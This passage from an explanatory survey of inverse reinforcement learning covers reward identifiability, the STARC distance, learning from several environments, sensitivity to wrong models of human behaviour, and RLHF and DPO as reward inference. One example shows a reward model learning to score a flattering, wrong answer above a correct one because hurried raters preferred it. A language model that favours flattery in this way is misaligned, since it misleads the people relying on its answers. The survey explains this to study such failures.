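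Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less. Someone who always takes cake when cake, soup and salad are on offer shows that they like cake best, but not whether they prefer soup or salad. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour generally doesn't determine the full ranking of policies unless the environment has just one state and two actions. It does reveal which policies are best, provided the person sometimes takes each action that ties for best. That is enough while cake is available, but not for choosing between soup and salad when it isn't.

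### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Simply subtracting one reward function from another gives a poor measure of how much they disagree. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but no preference, while two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close and disagree about everything. Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which takes three steps:

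1. Among all the versions of each reward function that differ by potential shaping and redistribution, pick the one with the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared rewards.
2. Divide it by that length, unless the length is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

For a repeated choice between three dishes, step 1 just subtracts the average reward. If someone's true rewards for cake, soup and salad are 2, 1 and 0, this gives 1, 0 and −1, and step 2 gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Here is how three possible inferences compare with the truth:

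| Inferred rewards (cake, soup, salad) | After standardising | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 |

The first two reward functions have the same best dish as the true one, so an observer who saw only optimal behaviour could not tell them apart. The third reverses the person's preferences, so its distance from the true function is 1. In general, a distance of 1 means that two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

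The distance is useful because it limits regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward R₁ under a policy π, and let d be the distance to the inferred reward R₂. If R₂ rates a policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · d · (max J₁ − min J₁)

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch which looks acceptable under R₂ would do a correspondingly large amount of harm.

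### How a small change can reverse a preference

Now suppose that the bakery starts putting jam pastries in 90% of its bags. The two customers no longer value the bag equally:

| True rewards | Bag with 50% jam | Bag with 90% jam |
|---|---|---|
| Jam 2, cheese 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Jam 0, cheese 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

If a plain roll is worth 1 to both customers, a machine shopping for the first should now buy the bag, and one shopping for the second should buy the roll. A complete record of what the customers bought under the old mix does not help the machine tell which of them it is shopping for.

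Skalse and Abate illustrate a full reversal with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If leftward moves earn the same rewards with opposite signs, and moves straight up or down earn 0, the two functions are equivalent on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where the robot always goes straight, it should head right under the first function and left under the second.

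A smaller change in the environment does not improve the guarantee. Skalse and Abate proved that, for all three standard behavioural models, if the transition function changes at all, even in a single state, two reward functions that perfectly fit the observed policy can be at a STARC distance of 1, the maximum, or arbitrarily close to it in the new environment. This holds for any observed policy. Suppose the share of jam pastries rises only from 50% to 51%. Under the old mix, rewards of 101 for jam and −99 for cheese average 1, and so do rewards of −99 for jam and 101 for cheese. Under the new mix, the first pair makes the bag worth 3 and the second makes it worth −1.

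They proved the same for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. If the soup has a potential of 100 instead of 10, the reward is 89 for cooking and −98 for dinner. With γ = 0.9, cooking still has a value of 0.8. With γ = 0.95, its value is 89 − 0.95 × 98 = −4.1, although under the original rewards it would be 0.9. This makes it harder to correct for human impatience. If a low discount factor is one of the person's mistakes, the machine has to plan with a higher one, and the inferred reward function may then lead it to choose the wrong action, even if the observer knew exactly how impatient the person was.

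These theorems describe worst cases. They show that a bad reward function fits the behaviour, not that a learner is likely to choose it. For small changes, the bad reward functions tend to have extreme values. If the observer knew that the rewards for both pastries lay between 0 and 2, the bag with 51% jam would be worth between 0.98 and 1.02, and a wrong guess would hardly matter. Skalse and Abate suggest a less pessimistic analysis in which the true reward function probably belongs to a limited set, such as the simple ones, and the learner searches only that set. They leave most of this to future work. Limiting the set would help exclude rewards of 101 and −99, but a taste for jam and a taste for cheese are equally simple and moderate, so the observer needs more evidence when the change is large.

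### Watching in more than one environment

The changed bakery can provide that evidence if the observer goes on watching. Call the customer's values for jam and cheese x and y. If choices between the bag and the roll show that the bag was worth 1 under the old mix and is worth 1.8 under the new one, then

0.5x + 0.5y = 1
0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8

and the only solution is x = 2 and y = 0.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for an experimenter who chooses the environments, such as a psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse. They describe two kinds of ambiguity. One is only notational, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The other arises when an experiment does not distinguish two reward functions that express different incentives, and more experiments can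 remove it. If the experimenter can impose any transition function, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

To see why so few might be enough, suppose someone values their favourite dish at 1 and their least favourite at 0. To find the value of soup, an experimenter offers them a choice between soup and a gamble that gives the favourite with probability p and the least favourite otherwise. A perfectly rational person takes the gamble whenever p is greater than soup's value. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01.

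Few experimenters have such complete control. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. But they assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, however strange.

Cao and colleagues instead assume maximal causal entropy. They show that an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, by knowing its policies under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Varying the discount factor seems hard to do with people, because a person would have to become more or less patient without wanting anything different. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses two experts instead, but they must share a reward function.

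Imperfect data also make the "sufficiently different" condition harder to meet. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs an example with two states and two actions in which the environments pass the mathematical test for being different enough, but the experts are only approximately optimal. The reward function inferred from these experts performs very badly in a third environment, losing about 4.81 where a reward of 1 at every step would total 10.

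The choice of environments can matter as much as how many there are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first produces a reward function that works in both, but even unlimited teaching in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. So letting people teach the machine does not by itself ensure that the reward it learns will hold in other environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same criticism of the original assistance game, which takes place in a single environment.

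### Choosing the most informative environment

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The method first uses expert demonstrations from each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

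They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either from a training set of ten environments or from only one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100. The environments in the "even" training sets all differed from each other to a similar degree, while some in the "uneven" sets were much more alike than others.

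| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Infers rewards, chooses environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Infers rewards, takes environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers rewards from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copies behaviour from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In this study, a reward function inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour, although Abbeel and Ng had called the reward function the most transferable definition of a task. Inferring the reward worked better than copying only when the learner had seen several environments. Choosing those environments well mattered most when the differences between them were uneven.

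In a second test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

The second part of the guarantee covers environments outside the available set, where the loss includes a term that no number of demonstrations can reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward function that none of the available environments reveals. A robotics laboratory can easily vary the weight of an object or the friction of a table to cover most of the conditions its robot will meet. Nobody can do the same for a world that powerful machines have changed, where an error about human values would matter most. Villin and colleagues also assume small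 environments, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that last assumption.

Villin and colleagues mention other recent work in which researchers accept the ambiguity and look for a reward function that remains reasonable despite it. That may limit the damage from a wrong choice, but it does not reveal what the person wants.

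### Restricting the form of the reward

An observer can also rule out some reward functions in advance. If a jam pastry is worth the same to a customer however they get it, the observer can infer what the customer hopes to find in the bag from the pastries they choose at the counter.

Many researchers let rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the next state. No two such reward functions differ by redistribution alone, so the theorem about changed transition functions no longer applies directly. But Skalse and Abate point out that a combination of the two changes survives:

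R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This version of potential shaping contains the transition function, so it cancels out only in the environment where the observer watched. Suppose the bag is the only source of jam pastries, and the customer eats the pastry one step after buying it. The shaping raises the reward for buying the bag by 4.5 and lowers the reward for anything the customer can do with a jam pastry by 10. With γ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of jam, the bag's total value changes by 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 0. With a 90% chance of jam, it changes by 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = −3.6.

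Stronger restrictions can remove this ambiguity too. For example, two reward functions that each reward only a single kind of step never differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can identify rewards that do not depend on the action. However, a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot that has to reach a goal, but people care about many things at once, and an observer who assumed they cared about only one would settle on a single, wrong reward function.

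### Why more environments do not reveal mistakes

All these remedies rely on a known behavioural model. Without one, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, no matter how many environments the observer watches. Suppose the observer sees how often a customer buys the bag instead of the roll, and considers the same two models as for the cake and soup: Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, and the temptation model, which reverses the Boltzmann probabilities. The roll is worth 1 under both models.

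| | Boltzmann-rational | Gives in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rewards | Jam 2, cheese 0 | Jam 0, cheese 2 |
| Buys the bag with 50% jam | 50% | 50% |
| Buys the bag with 90% jam | 69% | 69% |
| Buys the bag with 10% jam | 31% | 31% |

Under each model, the second mix was enough to determine the rewards exactly. But the two sets of rewards are opposites, and each, combined with its own model, predicts the same purchases for every mix the bakery could sell. A machine that buys pastries for this customer would choose jam under one model and cheese under the other.

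## How much does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred reward?

Someone can have a prize worth 4 now or a prize worth 6 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.5, so the later prize counts for only 0.5 × 6 = 3 and they take the first. A learner that knows the first prize is worth 4 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the second is worth at most 4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.44. If a machine using this estimate could later give the person either the second prize or one worth 5, with no delay for either, it would choose the one worth 5, even though the second prize is worth 6.

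More data makes the error worse. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the first prize 73.1% of the time, because they value it at 1 more than the later prize. A learner with enough observations to estimate this percentage accurately infers that the later prize is worth 3/0.9 = 3.33.

A more accurate model would have produced a smaller error. With an assumed discount factor of 0.51, the estimate would have been 3/0.51 = 5.88, close to 6. If errors always shrank this way, researchers could make IRL more reliable by steadily improving their models of people, without needing a perfect one. Two groups have studied whether they do, and their results seem at first to conflict.

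### What a learner can get wrong

A 2017 post by Steinhardt and Evans, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes how a learner can misjudge a person's options, information and long-term plans. Both writers think IRL is promising on the whole. Evans also led the work on temptation and false beliefs.

If a learner wrongly assumes that someone has an option, it may infer that they dislike it because they never choose it. Even recognising an action can require assumptions about the person. In one example, a pilot reflexively hits back at an attacker. The blow may or may not reveal something about his values, depending on mental processes that no video shows. Labelling it a deliberate action therefore already assumes something about those processes.

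A learner can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows or remembers. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A learner that assumes perfect memory might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants to keep resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. Since finishing earlier is slightly better, a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring enough to do the work. When she did it, the estimate went back almost to where it had started, because the learner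 now attributed all her behaviour to random mistakes. A second learner, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring enough.

A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their reward. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the correct goal that gets two days of their routine wrong predicts only 98, so a learner that goes by accuracy will select the wrong explanation. The mistake becomes apparent only if a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

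One could object that an observer who understands a student's goal should also better predict details, such as which chapter the student reads next. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than those built on linguists' theories of sentence structure. The available data also make goals hard to infer. Most records cover many people for a short time each, and even a long online record may show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam they were studying for.

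### Options the person never noticed

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines mistakes about a person's options in detail. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack on the same shelf that has more peanuts but dull packaging. A robot that thinks she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

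The robot's model is Boltzmann rationality over a choice set C, the set of options the person could have picked:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ_c′∈C exp(β r_θ(c′))

Here r_θ(c) is the reward of option c under the reward parameters θ. If C contains only the flashy pack, the shopper buys it with probability 1 whatever she likes, so the purchase is no evidence of her preferences. If the robot assumes that C contains both packs, it takes the purchase as evidence that she prefers the flashy one. With β = 1, and a robot that starts out thinking it equally likely that she values the flashy pack at 1 more or 1 less than the other, each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of "more" by e. After ten shopping trips the robot would put those odds at about 22,000 to one, when they should still be even.

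Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids, with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of routes, and the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. Regret in the table is how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the correct set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes helps by luck. Each row is an average of 24 trials.

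| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best one? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did, but one trial in the last row had a regret of 24.7. The robot does worst when the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad, but the set of routes the robot assumes they had leaves out the even worse ones and includes shorter routes with less lava. The person then seems to the robot to have deliberately chosen the longest route with the most lava, so it infers the opposite of what they want.

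A small, natural misunderstanding can also lead to high regret. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since that is what "goal" suggests. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. It wrongly inferred that the person had rejected this route, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows mirror each other. Real mistakes are unlikely to balance like this. For example, a designer who lists everything on a shelf will overestimate what shoppers notice much more often than underestimate it.

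They suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, because the largest losses occurred when the robot's set left out some of the person's options. This may help on average, but it would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's set already included every option the shopper had noticed and she still appeared to choose the worst pack in it.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

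Skalse and Abate developed a theory that covers every kind of wrong behavioural model. Call the assumed model f and the real one g. A person with the true reward function R\* follows the policy g(R\*), and the learner returns some reward function R_h that explains this policy under its own model, so that f(R_h) = g(R\*). The assumed model tolerates the error if R_h is always close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is and whichever fitting function the learner picks. (They add some technical conditions, such as that f must be able to produce every policy that g can.)

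Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper set a strict standard, requiring R_h to produce either exactly the same ranking of all policies as R\* or at least the same best policies. By either standard, a model that assumes the person is perfectly optimal has to be exactly right. Under that model, behaviour reveals only which actions are tied for best in each situation. If the person leaves out one of the tied actions or adds a worse one, the learner gets the list of best actions wrong.

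Boltzmann rationality does better, but if the goal is to recover the full ranking, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β. That error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The true β can differ between people with different reward functions, but it must be the same in everything one person does, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night. Maximal causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong α.

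If only the best policies matter, assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error in the model of the person. The person can behave in any way, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are the most likely. Suppose someone values cake at 2, soup at 1 and salad at 0, but chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. With β = 1 and soup's reward fixed at 0, the learner infers 0.92 for cake and 0.41 for salad. It wrongly ranks salad above soup, but still correctly ranks cake first.

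This covers many ordinary mistakes, since in many cases people choose the option that is best for them more often than any other. It doesn't cover someone who prefers soup but usually eats the cake on the counter.

### Tiny errors in the discount factor

The 2023 results do not distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate used the STARC distance and found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would.

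They proved that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, except in an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of the transition function, which in a behavioural model represents the probabilities as the person sees them. Both theorems apply to all three standard models. A distance of 0.5 is typical of two unrelated reward functions, so a guarantee no tighter than that would be of very little use.

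The soup example shows how this happens. The person discounts at 0.9 and gives −1 to cooking and 2 to the next day's dinner, for a combined value of 0.8. A learner that assumes 0.91 looks for a reward c for cooking and a reward d for dinner such that c + 0.91d = 0.8. Here are two of the many solutions:

| Cooking | Dinner | Value at 0.91 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.978 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
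| −181.2 | 200 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

Both fit the person's behaviour perfectly. A machine that plans with the person's real discount factor would cook the soup under the first solution but not under the second. (If it also planned with 0.91, the two errors would cancel and it would cook in both cases.)

The figure of 0.5 comes from this kind of ambiguity. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour under one discount factor can be 1 apart under another, so any third function is at least 0.5 away from one or both of them.

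Researchers can't avoid the problem by looking up the correct discount factor because, as Skalse and Abate note, estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely. But the results about wrong discount factors, like the theorems about new settings, describe worst cases. The second solution in the table has rewards about a hundred times larger than the true ones, so a learner that preferred moderate rewards would not choose it.

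### Tiny errors in the observed behaviour

A learner might also have a model that always predicts almost the right policy. Even a perfect model leaves a small error in the policy, because an observer can only approximate it from a limited number of actions. Skalse and Abate proved that small errors in the policy cause only small errors in the inferred reward function if, and only if, reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart.

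None of the usual models of imperfect choice meets this condition, and nor does any other continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a slight change in the rewards changes behaviour only slightly. At β = 1, someone who values cake at 0.01 more than soup chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their reward functions rank the dishes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, but their behaviour is almost identical. Even after 40,000 dinners, the typical random error in the observed share of cake choices would be a quarter of a percentage point, which is as large as the difference between either person's rate and 50%.

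In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate concede that this proof only shows a problem for reward functions very close to zero. People are unlikely to have such functions, and learners are unlikely to propose them. The 2024 version of the theorem shows that requiring the reward function to have a minimum size does not solve the problem. Adding large rewards that cancel out over time, as in potential shaping, makes the function large but still leaves the person with almost no preference between policies. Requiring a minimum size for the part of the reward that influences behaviour would exclude these cases too.

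The caveat makes the result much less worrying for dinner, where a mistake would leave this person only 0.01 worse off. But a nearly even split can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly, as many people may do with pensions. An observer who took the split as a sign of weak preferences would underestimate how much worse off a mistake could leave them.

### When the error stays in proportion

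Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their set-up, the learner is given the form of the reward function and must infer its parameters θ. It picks the estimate θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model of the person. They measure the error as the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² from the true parameters θ\*.

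They measure how wrong the model is by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real action probabilities p and the assumed ones q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

The divergence between the person's actual choice rates and the model's predictions is 0 when the two agree and grows as they differ. If someone chooses soup 75% of the time and the model predicts 73.1%, the divergence is about 0.0009.

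Their first main result, Theorem 2, is pessimistic. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, the person could really behave in a way that is arbitrarily close to the model, makes the recorded actions the most likely ones, and still leads to an error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum. In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are better if θ is near 1, and low numbers are better if θ is near 0. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. But θ is really near 0, and people with a low θ are strongly drawn to an interval around 1 that is so small it hardly affects their behaviour overall.

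Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to lie exactly where the recorded actions are. That seems right, since people's quirks do not depend on which of their actions someone records.

They exclude such cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, drawn as a curve over θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Theorem 3 then gives a limit on the average error:

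E ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[ D(π\* ‖ π̃) ]

The right-hand side averages the divergence between the real policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃ over the states the person visits, with both policies evaluated at the true θ\*. If a better model halves this average divergence, the limit on the squared error halves too.

With unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

1. At the true θ\*, the assumed model fits the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would, and the difference is the average divergence.
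2. The learner's choice θ̃ cannot fit better than a perfect model, so its advantage over θ\* is at most that divergence.
3. Because the curve bends, being a distance x from the best fit costs at least cx²/2. So x² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

The theorem requires the bend in both the assumed model and the person's real behaviour, but this argument needs it only in the assumed model, which the designer chooses.

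Suppose the unknown θ is the value of soup compared with a dish worth 0, and its true value is 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts that the person chooses soup 73.1% of the time. If they really choose it 75% of the time, the learner infers θ = log 3 = 1.099, a squared error of 0.0097. If θ is known to lie between −1.1 and 1.1, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.0099, only slightly above the actual error. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, the limit rises to 0.28, because people choose soup almost every time whether they value it at 4 or at 5.

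Log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 by 3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Two corollaries deal with the errors that Skalse and Abate found so damaging. If the person is wrong about the transition probabilities, or has a different discount factor from the assumed one, the divergence is at most

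2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²  or  2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

respectively. |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total error in the probabilities of an action's results. Both limits shrink to 0 along with the mistake, but they can be very loose. In the case of the two prizes, with R_max = 6, the second limit is 192, while the actual divergence is 0.66.

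### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested these predictions on three small grids. A goal worth 3 lay beyond some lava, a stopping place worth 1 was closer, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal from simulated people who underestimated the risk of going astray or discounted the future too heavily. The second test used Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning. In both tests, the reward error grew gradually with the divergence, and a small divergence never caused a large error.

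They then recorded ten people playing a version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten and gave the learner a series of models, ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was.

This evidence is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The learner had to find only one number each time, which leaves little room for several reward functions to fit equally well. In the test with real players, the models also improved along a direct path towards the correct one. Psychologists may instead correct one bias in a model and leave others in place, and the remaining biases might then distort the inferred reward more than before.

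### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The soup example fits both theories. If the learner knows that cooking is worth −1 and only has to infer the value of dinner, assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 makes it infer 1.978 instead of 2. Hong and colleagues describe this situation, because they assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best. If both rewards are unknown, −181.2 for cooking and 200 for dinner fit just as well, which is the situation Skalse and Abate describe. Strong log-concavity also excludes this ambiguity, since a curve that bends downwards everywhere has only one peak.

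Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit equally well in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues call their uniqueness assumption "rather strong". They made it because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem from a wrong model of the person, and they suggest studying the two together.

The two groups also measure error differently. If someone values cake at 0.01 more than soup and the learner infers −0.01, the squared distance between the parameters is 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1. Only the STARC distance bounds how much a machine can lose by maximising the inferred reward in a given environment. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, small disagreements between reward functions lead to large differences in performance, so they do not try to bound the loss in a new environment.

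Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues' theorem gives an average over the records a person might produce. Skalse and Abate suggest using a limited set of likely reward functions, which would narrow this gap. For human values, though, somebody would first have to find such a set and show that people's real reward functions belong to it.

### What is plausible for real people

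The conditions that keep the error small are most plausible in narrow tasks. An engineer who builds a parking assistant may know nearly everything about what drivers want except how they trade speed against comfort. That leaves one unknown number, which has a limited range and clearly affects drivers' choices, so a slightly wrong model of the driver should cause only a slight error in the inferred reward. A machine that has to learn what people value in general must estimate many unknown numbers, and some combinations of them will predict the same behaviour.

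Long-term plans are hard to interpret even when the possible explanations don't predict exactly the same behaviour. The person who works for 99 days behaves almost the same whether they enjoy the work or want the result. The curve over θ is then nearly flat between the two explanations, so c is tiny and the limit in Theorem 3 is too high to be useful. Designers can't easily check the divergence in the formula either, because it is measured at the true θ\*, which nobody knows for a real person. Ordinary accuracy tests measure the fit at the inferred θ̃ instead.

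An experiment could avoid this problem by paying people known amounts for different outcomes in a task with several steps. The learner would have to infer several payments at once, using models of varying quality. The experimenters could then compare the inferred and true rankings of policies, both in the original task and after changing it. This would show how often ordinary learning methods meet the worst cases, though it would still depend on people wanting the money and little else. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a rough idea of someone's bias can help considerably, but they searched only 64 candidate reward functions, none of them extreme.

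Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. Villin and colleagues give a guarantee that weakens only in proportion to how far the expert departs from the assumed behaviour. This supports the hopeful view, but in a setting where additional environments reduce the ambiguity. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation, a driver's failure to notice ice distorted the inferred reward.

Kim and colleagues' study of pedestrians and drivers is the closest to a test on real people. Switching to a better model of foresight changed the inferred rewards about as much as rerunning the same method did, so the rewards may not have been very sensitive to the model. But if repeated runs disagree that much, the method may be too unstable to show how much the model matters.

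## Reward inference applied to language models

Many language models learn from human feedback, and this training already infers a reward function from people's choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages:

1. Engineers fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference model.
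2. The reference model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns a score r(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x that explains their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The second stage is IRL from very short behaviour, since each observation is a single choice between two options.

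### Comparisons as choices

The reward model normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians had used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and two options, as in the choice between cake and soup.

The formula treats everything that makes raters choose A as part of A's reward. Suppose that raters with enough time would choose a correct answer over a flattering, wrong one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 2. If they are hurried and instead choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores that answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. More comparisons by equally hurried raters would not correct this. Purely random mistakes do less harm, because they shrink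 the difference between the scores without reversing it.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves when a learner can learn to pick a good answer from several that a reference model wrote, assuming that every answer is either good or bad and that the labels contain no mistakes. It can do so if and only if there is a limit to how many pairs of answers the candidate reward functions can label in every possible combination. If the reference model writes a good answer at least 10% of the time, 47 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of including one. Correct labels are a reasonable assumption for mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, but not for advice on whether to leave a job.

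### Reading a reward off a trained model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the goal of the third stage. For each prompt x, the language model π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and D is the KL divergence. (β now measures how strongly the penalty holds the model back, so it works like a temperature, the reverse of its role in Boltzmann rationality.) The derivation takes four steps:

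1. Written out, the goal is the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the model's answers.
2. Define a policy π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solving this definition for r and substituting it into the goal gives β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when π = π\*. So π\* is the best policy.
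4. The same definition, solved for r, is therefore a formula for the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers can therefore adjust the language model directly until these log ratios fit the raters' choices. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that this method worked at least as well as standard reinforcement learning on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

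Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. At β = 0.1, the first answer's reward is higher by 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22. At β = 1, the difference is 2.2 for the same two models. Someone who knew both models but not β could tell which answer had the higher reward, but not by how much.

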